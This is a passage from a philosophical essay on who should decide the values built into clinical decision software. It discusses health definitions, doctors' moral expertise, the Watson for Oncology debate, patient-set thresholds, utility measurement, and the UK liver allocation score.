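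The best reply to Putnam is that people can accept the description without the evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses this in connection with Foot's argument that a remark's rudeness follows from a description of it. If that argument works, a similar one should show that anyone who notices an overt sexual display must condemn it as lewd. But plenty of people see nothing wrong with such displays. A daughter can likewise accept every prediction about her father's CPR and still refuse to call it futile, because she thinks an extra day is worth having.

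Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, offer a way to separate the factual and evaluative parts of a concept without claiming that the factual description alone picks out the right cases. On one of their patterns, a "just" distribution of goods is one that is good and has some features of a certain general kind that make it good, but the word doesn't specify which features. A "benefit" could then be an effect on someone's health or life that has features which make it good for them. It still takes a value judgement to work out which effects qualify.

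Before a program can predict "benefit", its developers have to replace the word with something measurable, such as days of life gained. The prediction is then purely descriptive, and researchers can check it even if Putnam is right about ordinary language. A doctor reintroduces the value judgement by reading the number as a measure of benefit in the everyday sense. Labelling the number "expected days of life gained" on the screen would make that step easier to notice.

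### Does health have a value-free definition?

"Healthy" is the hardest case for Putnam, because it has a well-developed value-free definition. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the American philosopher Christopher Boorse defined an organism as healthy when all its parts function normally. A part's function is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction, and the part functions normally if it does this at least about as well as is typical for the organism's species, sex and age group. By this definition, a sixty-year-old woman whose kidneys filter far less blood than is typical at her age has a disease, whether or not she minds. The definition also applies to organisms whose health people may not care about, such as oaks and eels.

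Critics question Boorse's comparison groups. A man with a scarred liver might be typical of heavy drinkers his age, so Boorse needs a reason to compare him with all men his age instead. He can answer that age and sex reflect the biological design of the species and drinking doesn't. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma argues that biology alone doesn't determine which groups are the right ones, and that choosing them takes a value judgement. Boorse also accepted that the lower limit of "typical" is partly arbitrary, so his definition can't settle whether the short fourteen-year-old's growth hormone level counts as a deficiency.

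Other critics want to include harm in the definition. Jerome Wakefield, who writes mainly about mental illness, argues that a disorder is a dysfunction that is harmful by the standards of the person's society. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt defines health as the ability to reach one's vital goals, those necessary for at least minimal happiness. Boorse's definition fits kidney failure well, but the critics seem to have a stronger case about old age, height and mental illness, where what is typical often differs from what troubles people.

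Even if Boorse is right, his definition doesn't establish how much health is worth. A vasectomy makes a healthy man less healthy by Boorse's standard, because it stops his reproductive system from doing its job, but many men have good reasons to want one. A program that maximised normal functioning would advise against every vasectomy. It would also have to compare a loss of hearing with a loss of kidney function, and the definition provides no way to do that. Boorse accepted that treatment decisions need values from elsewhere, since calling a condition a disease doesn't imply that anyone should treat it.

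### Do doctors have moral expertise?

Veatch accuses the doctor in the thalidomide case of "generalization of expertise", or treating technical knowledge as if it qualified him to give moral advice. The doctor's training taught him about birth defects, but it didn't make him a better judge than the woman, her friends or her priest of which risks are worth taking. Veatch thinks the phrase "speaking as a..." is a sign of this mistake.

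He thinks doctors can't stick to facts, because even deciding which observations are significant takes values. He also thinks it would be wrong to try, because a doctor who ignored his own conscience would be like a plumber who unblocks pipes without asking questions. He prefers a relationship like a contract, in which the patient's values set the framework, the doctor makes the many small decisions within it, and a doctor who can't accept those terms in good conscience may withdraw.

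A hospital would make the mistake Veatch describes if it accepted a program's goal because the program predicts well. Bob comes close to the same mistake when he relies on studies of average outcomes to tell Alice what is best for her. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall worries that treatment software could bring back medical paternalism in this way.

Julian Savulescu, one of the philosophers who devised Alice's case, thinks doctors should say more about values. In *Rational non-interventional paternalism* (Savulescu, 1995), he argues that doctors ought to judge what is best for their patients, all things considered, and argue for that judgement without imposing it, hence "non-interventional". Patients can misjudge what is good for them, and some of their choices don't express their autonomy. If Alice refused chemotherapy because she was thinking of the much harsher drugs her mother had taken,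 a doctor who listed the facts and respected her refusal would have done little for her. *Paternalistic persuasion* quotes Savulescu's view that a doctor should be "an argument-provider" as well as provide facts, and reports that many writers on paternalism don't count rational persuasion as paternalistic.

Savulescu answers Veatch in *Liberal rationalism and medical decision-making* (1997). Veatch had come to think that doctors were so biased towards medical goals that they should stop guessing which treatment was best overall, and that patients should instead find doctors who shared their deepest values. Savulescu thinks this is plausible if what is good for people depends on their desires. But if some things are good for people whether or not they desire them, a like-minded doctor may only confirm a patient's mistakes, so doctor and patient need to reason together about the patient's values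 as well as her circumstances.

This may connect authority with truth too neatly. On the subjectivist account that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, what matters is what a person would want under ideal conditions. Patients can be wrong about that, so subjectivists also have a reason to want doctors who will argue with patients. Doctors can be wrong too. *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments*, which Savulescu co-wrote, says that under his model neither the patient's nor the doctor's value judgements are beyond correction.

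*Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* (Davies and Parker, 2022) explains that a doctor's opinion about values may be worth hearing because doctors have seen how illness affects people emotionally as well as physically, and can combine this with what they know about treatments. Much of this is factual knowledge that bears on values. A surgeon who has followed hundreds of patients with a colostomy bag may know that most of them minded it less than they had expected. She can tell the next patient this without moral expertise, and it may improve that patient's judgement.

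Davies and Parker also point out that some patients would rather not decide. In one American study of just over 2,000 people with chronic conditions, 69% said they preferred to leave medical decisions to their doctor. In a larger analysis that combined several studies, the figure was 32%. Davies and Parker propose letting such patients formally hand over a decision and take it back whenever they like. The doctor's authority would then come from the patient's permission and wouldn't require the doctor to be wiser about values than the patient.

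### When somebody has to decide

McLennan and colleagues defend a stronger claim, that the medical profession has the authority to make some value judgements without asking the patient. Their best example is the decision to stop CPR. A team can almost never be certain that another minute would be useless, so doctors who could make no value judgements would have to continue until they were exhausted. Somebody has to judge when the remaining chance is too small to be worth pursuing, and the patient cannot be asked.

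They also argue that whether a treatment is medically indicated, meaning there is a valid reason to use it, is partly a value judgement and the doctor's responsibility. But they don't think doctors may impose their own idea of a good life. For example, CPR might be right for a terminally ill patient who wants to live another month to see her daughter's wedding, even if it would be wrong for most people in her condition. They want doctors to admit that these are value judgements and stop presenting them as purely scientific.

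The CPR example shows that somebody must decide quickly and that the doctors are the people in the room, not that they are especially good judges of what a small chance of survival is worth. It also gives little support to developers who choose a program's goal, because they make that choice months or years before anyone uses the program and have time to ask patients and the public.

*Objective Standards of Medical Judgment* (2026) gives another reason why doctors' values enter their judgements. If "benefit" meant only whatever the patient values, a doctor's duty to benefit patients would add nothing to her duty to respect their wishes. The two duties stay separate because doctors may draw on their own values when they judge benefit and harm. This explains current practice, but a patient whose doctor has unusual values could fairly ask why those values should count.

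### Deferring without giving up control

Patients rely on experts for most of what they know about treatments. In *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* (Brown, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Rebecca Brown argues that this reliance doesn't by itself threaten their autonomy. People need true beliefs to act on their values, so a man who doesn't know that a vasectomy will make him infertile can't make an autonomous decision to have one. Autonomy also doesn't require deciding alone, and a patient can weigh a doctor's word like any other evidence.

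Brown thinks problems arise when doctors' expertise is weaker than it looks. A woman with early breast cancer may be able to choose between removal of the breast and a smaller operation followed by radiotherapy. Neither is clinically better, so her doctor's expertise can't determine which is best for her. Doctors may also be more or less willing to take risks than their patients without either noticing. They can misunderstand the numbers too. Brown cites studies that asked doctors three simple questions, such as converting a percentage into a number out of 1,000, and between 28% and 40% of them got at least one wrong.

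A patient who overrates her doctor gives the doctor's advice too much weight, and so loses some control over the decision. A patient who knows the doctor's limits is better off. But Brown thinks she may still have to defer, because the doctor probably knows more than she does and because going against medical advice takes unusual confidence.

Brown describes two models of deferring to experts. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that a patient should replace her own reasons with the expert's belief, because the expert is more likely to be right. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey treats experts as advisers whose testimony should be weighed with the other evidence. Brown favours the adviser model, partly because it discourages people from deferring too readily.

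Zagzebski's account may still suit a well-tested risk score. A patient who reads that her risk of a stroke is 7% usually has no better evidence of her own, so she loses little by adopting the figure. The account is much less suited to a claim that a treatment is "optimal", because the patient has a good deal of evidence about how much she would mind the treatment, and the program may have none.

### Could a program have evaluative expertise?

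Brown reviews several accounts of what makes someone an expert, and a program would have to meet a different test under each. One account, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses, defines experts as people who have substantially more true beliefs about a subject than most people, and fewer false ones. A program could be an expert on values in this sense only if some value judgements were true and it got them right more often than the people it advises. Those people would also need evidence of this to have a good reason to defer to it.

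That evidence would be hard to collect. Meteorologists can compare a forecast with the weather, but no later event shows whether six months of life were worth the nausea. If Alice has chemotherapy and is glad she did, that is some evidence, but she might have been just as glad of a peaceful few weeks at home. Putnam notes that science has a related problem, since scientists can't check whether simple, coherent theories tend to be true without relying on standards such as simplicity and coherence. But scientists at least agree on most of those standards.

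Goldman also discusses an account on which an expert is someone who can help others solve problems. This account doesn't require moral truths, so an expressivist could accept it too. A chatbot might help a patient realise that she had confused two side effects, or that she cared more about living independently than about living longer. Researchers could test whether patients who used it understood their options better and gave the same answers a month later. They would also have to check that it hadn't talked patients into wanting something else, since a persuasive chatbot could also produce stable answers.

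Measuring how often a program agrees with physicians would be a simpler test, but the program that always chose the majority's answer would score highest, and the majority may be wrong. Chandak and colleagues found such disagreement among physicians with VALUEPRISM. When 25 physicians split 18 to 7, a program that chooses the majority's answer agrees with 72% of them, the highest agreement possible.

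The French mathematician Condorcet showed when a majority is likely to be right. If each of 25 doctors independently has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 15% of the time, and a larger group would do worse. Wilkinson and colleagues use this result to argue that agreement among doctors is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good decision. The calculation assumes that there is a correct answer and that the doctors don't share biases.

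Doctors may well share some biases about treatment. Wilkinson and colleagues cite studies showing that doctors want less life-sustaining treatment than patients do, and that their end-of-life decisions vary with their age, gender and religion. In one simulation, a patient and his wife expressed clear wishes about intensive care, and fewer than half of the doctors followed them. A program that closely matched these doctors would have learned to ignore such wishes too.

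Agreement with doctors is more informative when they are nearly unanimous for good reasons. If a program advised against pain relief for a child with a broken leg, we could reasonably conclude that the program was faulty. But agreement on easy cases isn't much evidence of good judgement on hard ones.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that in hard cases doctors should set out the range of reasonable answers instead of looking for a single right one. They describe a couple whose unborn baby had several serious abnormalities. With surgery he would probably live, possibly with normal intelligence. Most of the newborn specialists wanted to operate, while the obstetricians thought palliative care was also reasonable. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a team should be able to offer palliative care if even one member supports it after careful thought and is prepared to take over as the responsible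 doctor. Requiring that member to be prepared to take over is meant to ensure that they take the decision as seriously as the treating doctor does. A program could list options the team had missed, but it couldn't serve as the supporting member, because it can't take over the baby's care.

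## Does using the patient's own values settle the matter?

If developers have no special authority to decide what six more months of life are worth, they could build programs that rely on the patient's judgement instead. Alice would then state what she wanted from treatment before Bob's program ranked her options. Rosalind McDougall called for systems of this kind in 2019, and other philosophers have since disputed both the problem she described and her solution.

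### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) discusses Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. The program read a patient's medical record, searched the research literature and sorted possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, meaning how long patients live without the cancer coming back. Doctors could separately look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia.

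McDougall objected that the program applied the same goal to every patient, although some people with terminal cancer would choose palliative care over more chemotherapy. She also objected that it gave doctors and patients no reason to notice this goal, so they might assume the computer had worked out the right answer. She feared that deference to computers would replace deference to doctors.

She described Watson's goal as maximising lifespan, which isn't quite accurate. A treatment can delay a cancer's return without helping the patient live longer, so the ranking could have misled even a patient who only wanted to live as long as possible.

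McDougall thinks the patient's values should determine the ranking of treatments in the first place, and that letting the patient object after seeing the list is too late. She therefore proposes "value-flexible" design, in which the program ranks treatments by each patient's own goals. Designers had mostly used an existing method, value-sensitive design, to build in values that a whole community shares. McDougall's precedent is a simulation for urban planning. Its designers knew that the people involved disagreed strongly, so they favoured nobody's values and let each group judge the plans by its own.

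Di Nucci makes three objections to McDougall in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019). One is that McDougall confuses AI, which Di Nucci thinks of as imitating human abilities, with machine learning, which Watson uses. Most researchers count machine learning as a branch of AI, and the label doesn't affect whether a ranking reflects what a patient wants.

He also thinks McDougall underestimates personalised medicine, because a program that can process huge amounts of data could take account of many patients' values, perhaps better than an overworked oncologist could. But she was asking for just such a program, so they agree more than it seems from his objection. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) replied that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

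Di Nucci's most important objection is that she conflates evidence-based advice with decision-making. He argues that Watson only advises, and the doctor and patient decide. He thinks patients should help make the decision but not produce the evidence. He adds that doctors could always pressure patients by how they presented the options, so computers didn't create this problem. He even suggests that including the patient's point of view in the calculation might make the advice opaque and "not purely medical".

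Di Nucci is right about predictions, since a patient's hopes shouldn't affect the estimate of her chance of survival. But ranking treatments also requires a goal. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that chemotherapy regimens can differ in how they trade longer life against comfort, so sorting them into "recommended" and "for consideration" already takes a value judgement, and Watson's advice was never purely medical. The worry about opacity is more serious, because if a program combines predictions and preferences into one score, a doctor can't tell whether a treatment came second because it works less well or because the patient dislikes needles. Developers could avoid this by displaying the predictions and the patient's weights separately.

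Di Nucci later moved closer to McDougall's position. In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) still separate advice from decisions, but accept that doctors can give a program anything from very little influence to full control. They also accept that disease-free survival isn't always the right goal, and that by choosing this goal, IBM made a contested one the default.

Watson was a disappointment. In an IBM-funded Indian study, its advice matched that of local experts in 96.4% of lung cancers and 81.0% of colon cancers, but a match meant only that the experts' choice was in the green or amber groups. South Korean studies found agreement of about 40%. Di Nucci and colleagues report that hospitals in South Korea and Copenhagen tried the program and decided not to adopt it. In 2018, journalists reported on internal IBM documents suggesting that Watson had often given unsafe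 and incorrect advice. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell its Watson Health division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

Some of Watson's disagreements with local doctors may have reflected different priorities rather than mistakes. The New York specialists had trained Watson on their preferred treatments. In a Thai study, its recommendations differed from those of local oncologists partly because the oncologists followed non-American guidelines for some cancers.

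Debrabander and Mertes (2021) returned to the dispute in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, using the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy. They argue that the way Watson presents its results might affect patients' decisional autonomy, roughly their ability to make up their own minds, and that the way it produces knowledge might affect their practical autonomy, or their ability to act on what they decide.

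They also propose measuring Watson's effect on autonomy by value-congruence, which is how well the treatments patients choose match what they say matters to them. The test comes from research on leaflets and websites that help patients choose. Researchers could compare patients whose doctors used the program with patients whose doctors didn't, which would settle part of the dispute with evidence. But the test would be unreliable if the program also influenced what patients said mattered to them. A patient who sees a list ranked by survival might decide that survival matters most to her, and her choice would then match her stated values. Researchers would need to ask patients about their values before they saw the list.

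### Letting patients set the threshold

Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski made a related proposal in 2022 for programs that estimate the probability of disease. Since patients disagree about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, they argue, no single threshold suits everyone. Their main example is breast screening, where a program estimates the chance of cancer from a mammogram and someone must decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. They compare three ways of setting the threshold:

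- The developers build in one threshold for everybody, and the doctor sees only the recommendation.
- The program reports the probability, and the doctor and patient decide whether it is high enough to act on.
- The program uses information about the patient's values and attitude to risk to recommend a threshold for her.

They reject the built-in threshold and support further research on the other two, as long as a doctor makes or reviews the final recommendation. But Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a news article from the institute where Creel was a fellow, says they recommend only one option, giving the doctor the probability. The article assumes that a program with personalised thresholds would leave the doctor out, but in the original proposal the doctor can overrule the program.

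According to the same article, patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected approaches that left the doctor out, and preferred that doctors combine the program's percentage with the patient's values. Birch and his colleagues report surveying American patient-advocacy groups. Most respondents were comfortable with some use of AI if a human also read the scan. Most also worried that a doctor or program might hide uncertainty about the result, or deal with it without considering their preferences. Members of advocacy groups may have stronger views than other patients. The survey is also stronger evidence about which systems patients would trust than about which lead to better decisions.

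To learn what patients want, the team suggests a questionnaire like the ones financial advisers give investors. It might ask whether a patient would risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour to avoid missing a cancer. Someone then has to convert her answers into a threshold, and this can easily go wrong. Stanford HAI suggests a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. By the threshold formula, 90% means that she considers an unnecessary follow-up nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Hardly anyone would say that, even if they were strongly averse to treatment. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a program could use a patient's answers and still misrepresent her values.

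Many patients haven't heard of over-diagnosis, in which screening finds a cancer that would never have caused trouble. Others have no preference or would rather not give one. Birch and his colleagues accept that the program needs a sensible default threshold for these patients, so somebody else's values still determine what happens to them. Basu's pilot study of language models suggests that even when patients do state a preference, a program may respond only slightly to it.

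### Turning values into numbers

Besides the time trade-off and the standard gamble, Yu and colleagues describe a simpler way to measure utilities, the rating scale. Suppose a man with prostate cancer is considering an operation that would leave him incontinent. On a scale from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health), he puts life with incontinence at 70, which gives a utility of 0.7. In a time trade-off, he says ten years with incontinence would be worth eight and a half years in good health, which gives 0.85.

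For a standard gamble, the interviewer describes an imaginary cure. If it works, he will live ten years in normal health, and if it fails, he will die at once. His alternative is ten years with incontinence for certain. He would take the cure if it had a 99% chance of working and refuse it if the chance were 80%. At 90% he has no preference. Since normal health counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected utility of the cure is then

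0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

He values life with incontinence equally, so its utility is also 0.90.

These answers are invented, but real patients' answers also vary with the method, partly because each method involves a different question. On the rating scale, the patient doesn't have to give anything up. The standard gamble involves a risk of death, so a man who is terrified of dying suddenly may appear hardly to mind being incontinent.

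The choice of method can determine which treatment is optimal. Suppose he would live ten years with the operation, or eight years in normal health without it. The operation gives him 7 QALYs by the rating scale, 8.5 by the time trade-off and 9 by the standard gamble, compared with 8 without it. A program would advise against the operation if it used the rating scale and recommend it if it used either of the other methods, even though the same man answered all three questions on the same day.

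The values people express also depend on how a question is worded. In 1982, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky asked patients, doctors and students to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Surgery offered a better chance of living five years, but 10% of patients died during or soon after it. When the researchers gave the figures as chances of survival, 18% chose radiotherapy, compared with 44% when they gave the same figures as chances of death. A developer could base a program on either set of answers and claim that it follows people's values.

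Showing patients both versions may help, but it won't reveal their true preference if they don't yet have one. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic argue that people often construct their preferences while answering the question. Few men have thought about how many years of life they would exchange for continence, and the interviewer's description may shape what they decide. This can be good, since a careful conversation helps people work out what they care about, but the program should treat the answer as provisional. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) recommends asking patients about their preferences directly and making plans that they can revise, because a precise score can end the discussion too early. Researchers have yet to test whether the framework improves decisions.

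Analysts often use group averages instead of interviewing each patient, but an average may not match any patient's values. Suppose half of the men facing this operation rate life with incontinence at 0.95 and the other half at 0.55. The average is 0.75, but the operation is worth having only for men whose rating is above 0.8. A program that used the average would advise every man against the operation, which would be wrong for half of them.

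Group discussions have a similar problem. In the nominal group technique, participants write down their preferences independently before discussing them and voting. Yu and colleagues explain that this can reduce groupthink, but the result still needn't match any one person's preferences. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* notes that a model's outputs might match the views of most insurers but conflict with those of most patients. Hospitals could learn this from a label, but the label couldn't show a doctor whether her next patient agrees with the majority.

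### When neither treatment is better

All these methods assume that numbers can represent a patient's values. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that for some choices they can't. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains Chang's view that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Chang's example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, but her argument also applies to treatment. In Brown's example, a woman with early breast cancer can have the breast removed or have a smaller operation with radiotherapy. Suppose the radiotherapy would last five weeks.

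1. She has thought carefully about both options, and neither is better for her overall.
2. The smaller operation with four weeks of radiotherapy would be better than the same operation with five.
3. But the four-week version is still not better for her than removing the breast.
4. If the two original options were equally good, improving one of them would make it better than the other.
5. So they aren't equally good, and neither is better. They must be on a par.

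No utility function can represent this pattern. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Neither original option is better, so they must have the same utility. The four-week version must have a higher utility than the five-week one, and therefore a higher utility than removing the breast, which contradicts step 3. Goodman concludes that machine learning can't represent hard choices like this one, because it needs a single number to optimise, and that people should make such choices themselves.

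Parity would also affect programs that learn values from people's choices. If the woman has the breast removed, a program would infer that this option was at least as good for her as the other. But Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can give herself a new reason to choose one by committing herself to it. The program would wrongly treat this new commitment as an existing preference.

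One could reply that the woman just doesn't know which option is better for her. Chang answers that someone who has tasted both desserts knows exactly how they taste, and may still find that neither is tastier. This answer is less convincing for operations, because patients can't try them first. Some choices that seem hard in Chang's sense may become easier once a patient talks to people who have had each treatment.

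Another reply is that the woman's values are imprecise, an idea the philosopher Derek Parfit developed. Suppose five weeks of radiotherapy would lower her well-being by 10 points and four weeks would lower it by 9. Losing a breast would lower it by somewhere between 6 and 14 points, and there is no fact about exactly how much. Four weeks of radiotherapy is better than five whatever the figure for losing a breast. Removing the breast is better than either version of the smaller operation if that figure is 6, and worse than both if it is 14. This reproduces Chang's pattern without adding a new relation to "better", "worse" and "equally good".

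Defenders of this reply can accept that no single utility function captures the choice and use a set of functions instead, one for each figure in the range. A program could then call a treatment optimal only if it scored highest on all of them, and otherwise report that the patient's values don't determine an answer. Chang objects that it is fine to settle a merely vague comparison arbitrarily, for instance by tossing a coin, but that doing so would seem wrong in a hard choice. Her critics could answer that it seems wrong only because so much is at stake. Whoever is right, a program that always names a single optimum will sometimes name one that the patient's values don't determine.

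### Why should the patient's values decide?

A well-designed value-flexible program would meet McDougall's original complaint. Its recommendation for Alice would take account of her granddaughter's birth, and the developers would no longer decide how much the extra months were worth. But the developers and the hospital would still have made the value judgement that Alice's values should govern her treatment. There are good reasons for that judgement, since she has to live with the results and usually knows best what matters to her. Veatch's objection to doctors who claim moral expertise also supports leaving the choice to her, although having the authority to decide doesn't make her decision right.

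It isn't always clear which of a patient's values to use, either. *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* (Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, 2024) reviews 115 papers and describes value-flexible design, in which each user can have different settings, as a way to bypass conflicts between people. In one of its examples, a device that helps people with dementia find their way around a city could have one setting for those who put freedom first and another for those who put safety first. But most people want both, so someone still has to choose. If a woman's dementia has changed her preferences, "use the patient's values" doesn't settle whether the device should follow what she wants now or what she wanted before she became ill.

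Separate settings also work only if one patient's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. A patient with a sore throat might want an antibiotic on the small chance that it helps. The antibiotic could be optimal by her own values, but each unnecessary prescription contributes to antibiotic resistance, which harms other people. A program that used only her values would not account for that harm.

When two patients need the same liver, a program using the first patient's values would recommend giving it to her, and one using the second patient's values would recommend giving it to him. Both recommendations could be correct relative to their goals, but the hospital can follow only one. Comparing the patients' utilities wouldn't settle the choice, because each patient's utility is measured on a scale from their own death to their own full health. If she rates life after a transplant at 0.9 and he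 rates it at 0.7, the interviews don't show that the range from death to full health is worth the same for both. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists considerations that might matter in such cases, including the chance of survival, age, dependents and past injustice. Neither patient's own values can establish how much weight the hospital should give to each consideration.

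## What can optimal mean when treating one patient means another goes without?

A patient who chooses surgery in the hope of a longer life both takes the risk of dying and gets any extra years, but when two patients need the same liver, one gets the years and the other bears the loss. A calculation can show which choice produces more life in total, but the patient who goes without can fairly ask why someone else's gain should justify her loss.

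### One person's gain and another's loss

The American philosopher John Rawls raised this objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most total well-being. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argues that utilitarians take a rule that suits one person and apply it to a whole society. It is sensible for someone to have a painful filling today to prevent a worse toothache next month, because she is the one who avoids the toothache. But when a society hurts one person to spare another a greater pain, the person who is hurt isn't the one who benefits. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers call this distinction the separateness of persons.

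Utilitarians reply that they take everyone seriously by giving each person's well-being the same weight. They can add that with one liver and two patients, somebody loses whatever the hospital does, so the objection can't rule out choosing between them. But if the objection is right, "this produces the most life-years" isn't a complete answer to the patient who goes without. Rawls designed his principles of justice for a society's main institutions, so they don't determine which patient should get the liver.

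John Taurek, another American philosopher, went further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin, for roughly these reasons:

1. Each of the six stands to lose the same thing, their own life.
2. If the one person owned the drug, he could permissibly use it to save himself.
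3. So he needn't accept that the five deaths would be a worse outcome than his own, and neither need a stranger who is deciding for all six.
4. Nobody suffers five deaths, so the five losses don't add up to a greater loss for anyone.
5. Equal concern for all six therefore means giving each of them an equal chance.

Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that the third step doesn't follow, because people may be allowed to favour themselves even when the result is worse overall, but that doesn't justify a stranger in making the same choice.

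The best-known reply to Taurek comes from the philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon. Suppose a doctor can save either Ann or Ben, and a coin toss seems fair. Then Cath arrives, and the doctor can save either Ann alone or both Ben and Cath. If the doctor still tosses a coin, Ann's and Ben's chances are unchanged, as if Cath's life added nothing to the case for saving her and Ben. Kamm and Scanlon think that Ann's and Ben's claims balance, and that Cath's should break the tie. Taurek could answer that Cath does count, because she now has a 50% chance of living. Michael Otsuka objects that Cath's claim outweighs Ann's only in combination with Ben's, so the reply relies on the adding up that Taurek rejects. The reply still seems strong, because it is based on a particular person's complaint about the coin toss rather than the size of a total.

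Transplant teams face a version of this case. Surgeons can sometimes divide a liver, giving the smaller part to a child and the larger part to an adult. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, sets the rules in *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). If a donor liver meets the criteria for splitting and there is a suitable child, it must be split even if another adult needs the whole liver. The policy makes exceptions for some patients with higher priority, such as those whose livers have suddenly failed. On Taurek's view, the fact that a split liver can save two people is not in itself a reason for this rule.

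### Eight principles

Most donor livers go to one person, so counting lives doesn't settle who that should be. Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed the alternatives in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009) and sorted eight principles by their aims:

| Aim | Principles |
|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery; first come, first served |
| Favour the worst off | Sickest first; youngest first |
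| Maximise total benefit | Save the most lives; save the most years of life |
| Promote or reward usefulness | Favour people who can help others, such as nurses in an epidemic; favour people who have already helped, such as past organ donors |

They argue that no single principle is enough. First come, first served favours people who have the money and connections to reach a specialist early. Sickest first can give organs to patients who won't live long with them, and it overlooks people who are less ill now but will be just as ill later. A lottery ignores the difference between a patient who would gain forty years of life and one who would gain four months.

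Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel propose combining several principles in a "complete lives system", which gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40. They think a 20-year-old has a stronger claim than a 65-year-old because she has lived fewer years, even if both would gain the same number from treatment. They don't regard this as unfair discrimination, since everyone who is now 65 was once 20. They rank adolescents above infants because adolescents have plans and attachments that death would cut short, and because other people have invested in their upbringing. A 65-year-old with weeks to live could reply that having lived longer doesn't make her need less urgent. Evidence about survival can show how much each patient stands to gain, but it can't settle that dispute.

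### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

Before 2018, UK donor livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a recipient, mainly by need. Since 20 March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has offered most livers from adults who died of brain injury to named patients across the country. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, these make up about half of all donor livers. Livers from people who died after their hearts stopped still go to nearby centres, where doctors choose the recipient.

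The national scheme already combines several of the eight principles. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed come first, in order of waiting time. Most other adults have chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and the Transplant Benefit Score ranks them. A smaller group has "variant syndromes", conditions that justify a transplant for other reasons, and these patients queue by waiting time. A computer chooses at random between these two lists, giving the smaller group a 10% chance of each liver, in line with its share of new patients.

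The score uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and the type of liver disease, and six about the donor. One statistical model predicts the patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next five years if she receives this liver. Another makes the same prediction if she stays on the list without a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) is the total difference between them:

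TBS = Σ [P(alive on day t | this liver) − P(alive on day t | no transplant)]

The sum covers five years, from day 1 to day 1,826. Adding up a patient's daily chances of being alive gives the number of days she can expect to live within that period. A score of 700 therefore means the liver is predicted to add 700 days of life over five years. Because the donor affects the prediction, the same patient can rank first for one liver and tenth for another.

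Most people on the liver waiting list eventually get a transplant, and any estimate of survival without one has to allow for that. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, explains that the sickest patients used to leave the list first because they were given priority for livers. If analysts stopped following patients at that point, waiting would look safer than it was. The original model corrected for this by giving more weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list. Whether the correction is accurate is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on any view of fairness.

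### Need, utility and benefit

The scheme's designers considered three goals. Need puts first the person who would die soonest without a transplant. Utility, in this debate, has a narrower meaning than in decision analysis and puts first the person who would live longest after the transplant. Benefit puts first the person whose life the transplant would extend the most. Three invented patients show how these can conflict:

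| Patient | Days without the liver | Days with it | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 900 | 700 |
| B | 1,200 | 1,700 | 500 |
| C | 400 | 1,500 | 1,100 |

Patient A is the optimal recipient by need, B by utility and C by benefit. This disagreement would remain even if every prediction were exactly right, because A could still argue that she will die in seven months without the liver, and C could argue that it would give him 400 more days than it would give her.

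All three goals can be expressed as a single score, the days with the liver minus w times the days without it. Setting w at 0 gives utility, 1 gives benefit, and a large enough w gives the same order as need. In this example, B ranks first when w is below 0.25, C when it is between 0.25 and 3, and A when it is above 3. The UK score sets w at 1, so it counts a day without the liver as much as a day with it. That is a natural choice for anyone who wants to maximise days gained, but someone who thinks the sickest deserve extra priority has no particular reason to choose it.

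The choice of goal also affects how accurate the ranking can be. The British Liver Trust explains that doctors can predict fairly well who is likely to die without a transplant, but that survival afterwards is hard to predict. Ranking by benefit requires both predictions, so an error in either can put the wrong patient first, whereas ranking by need requires only the easier one. Most national schemes rank by need, which the Trust notes is also easier to understand.

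### How the designers found an optimum

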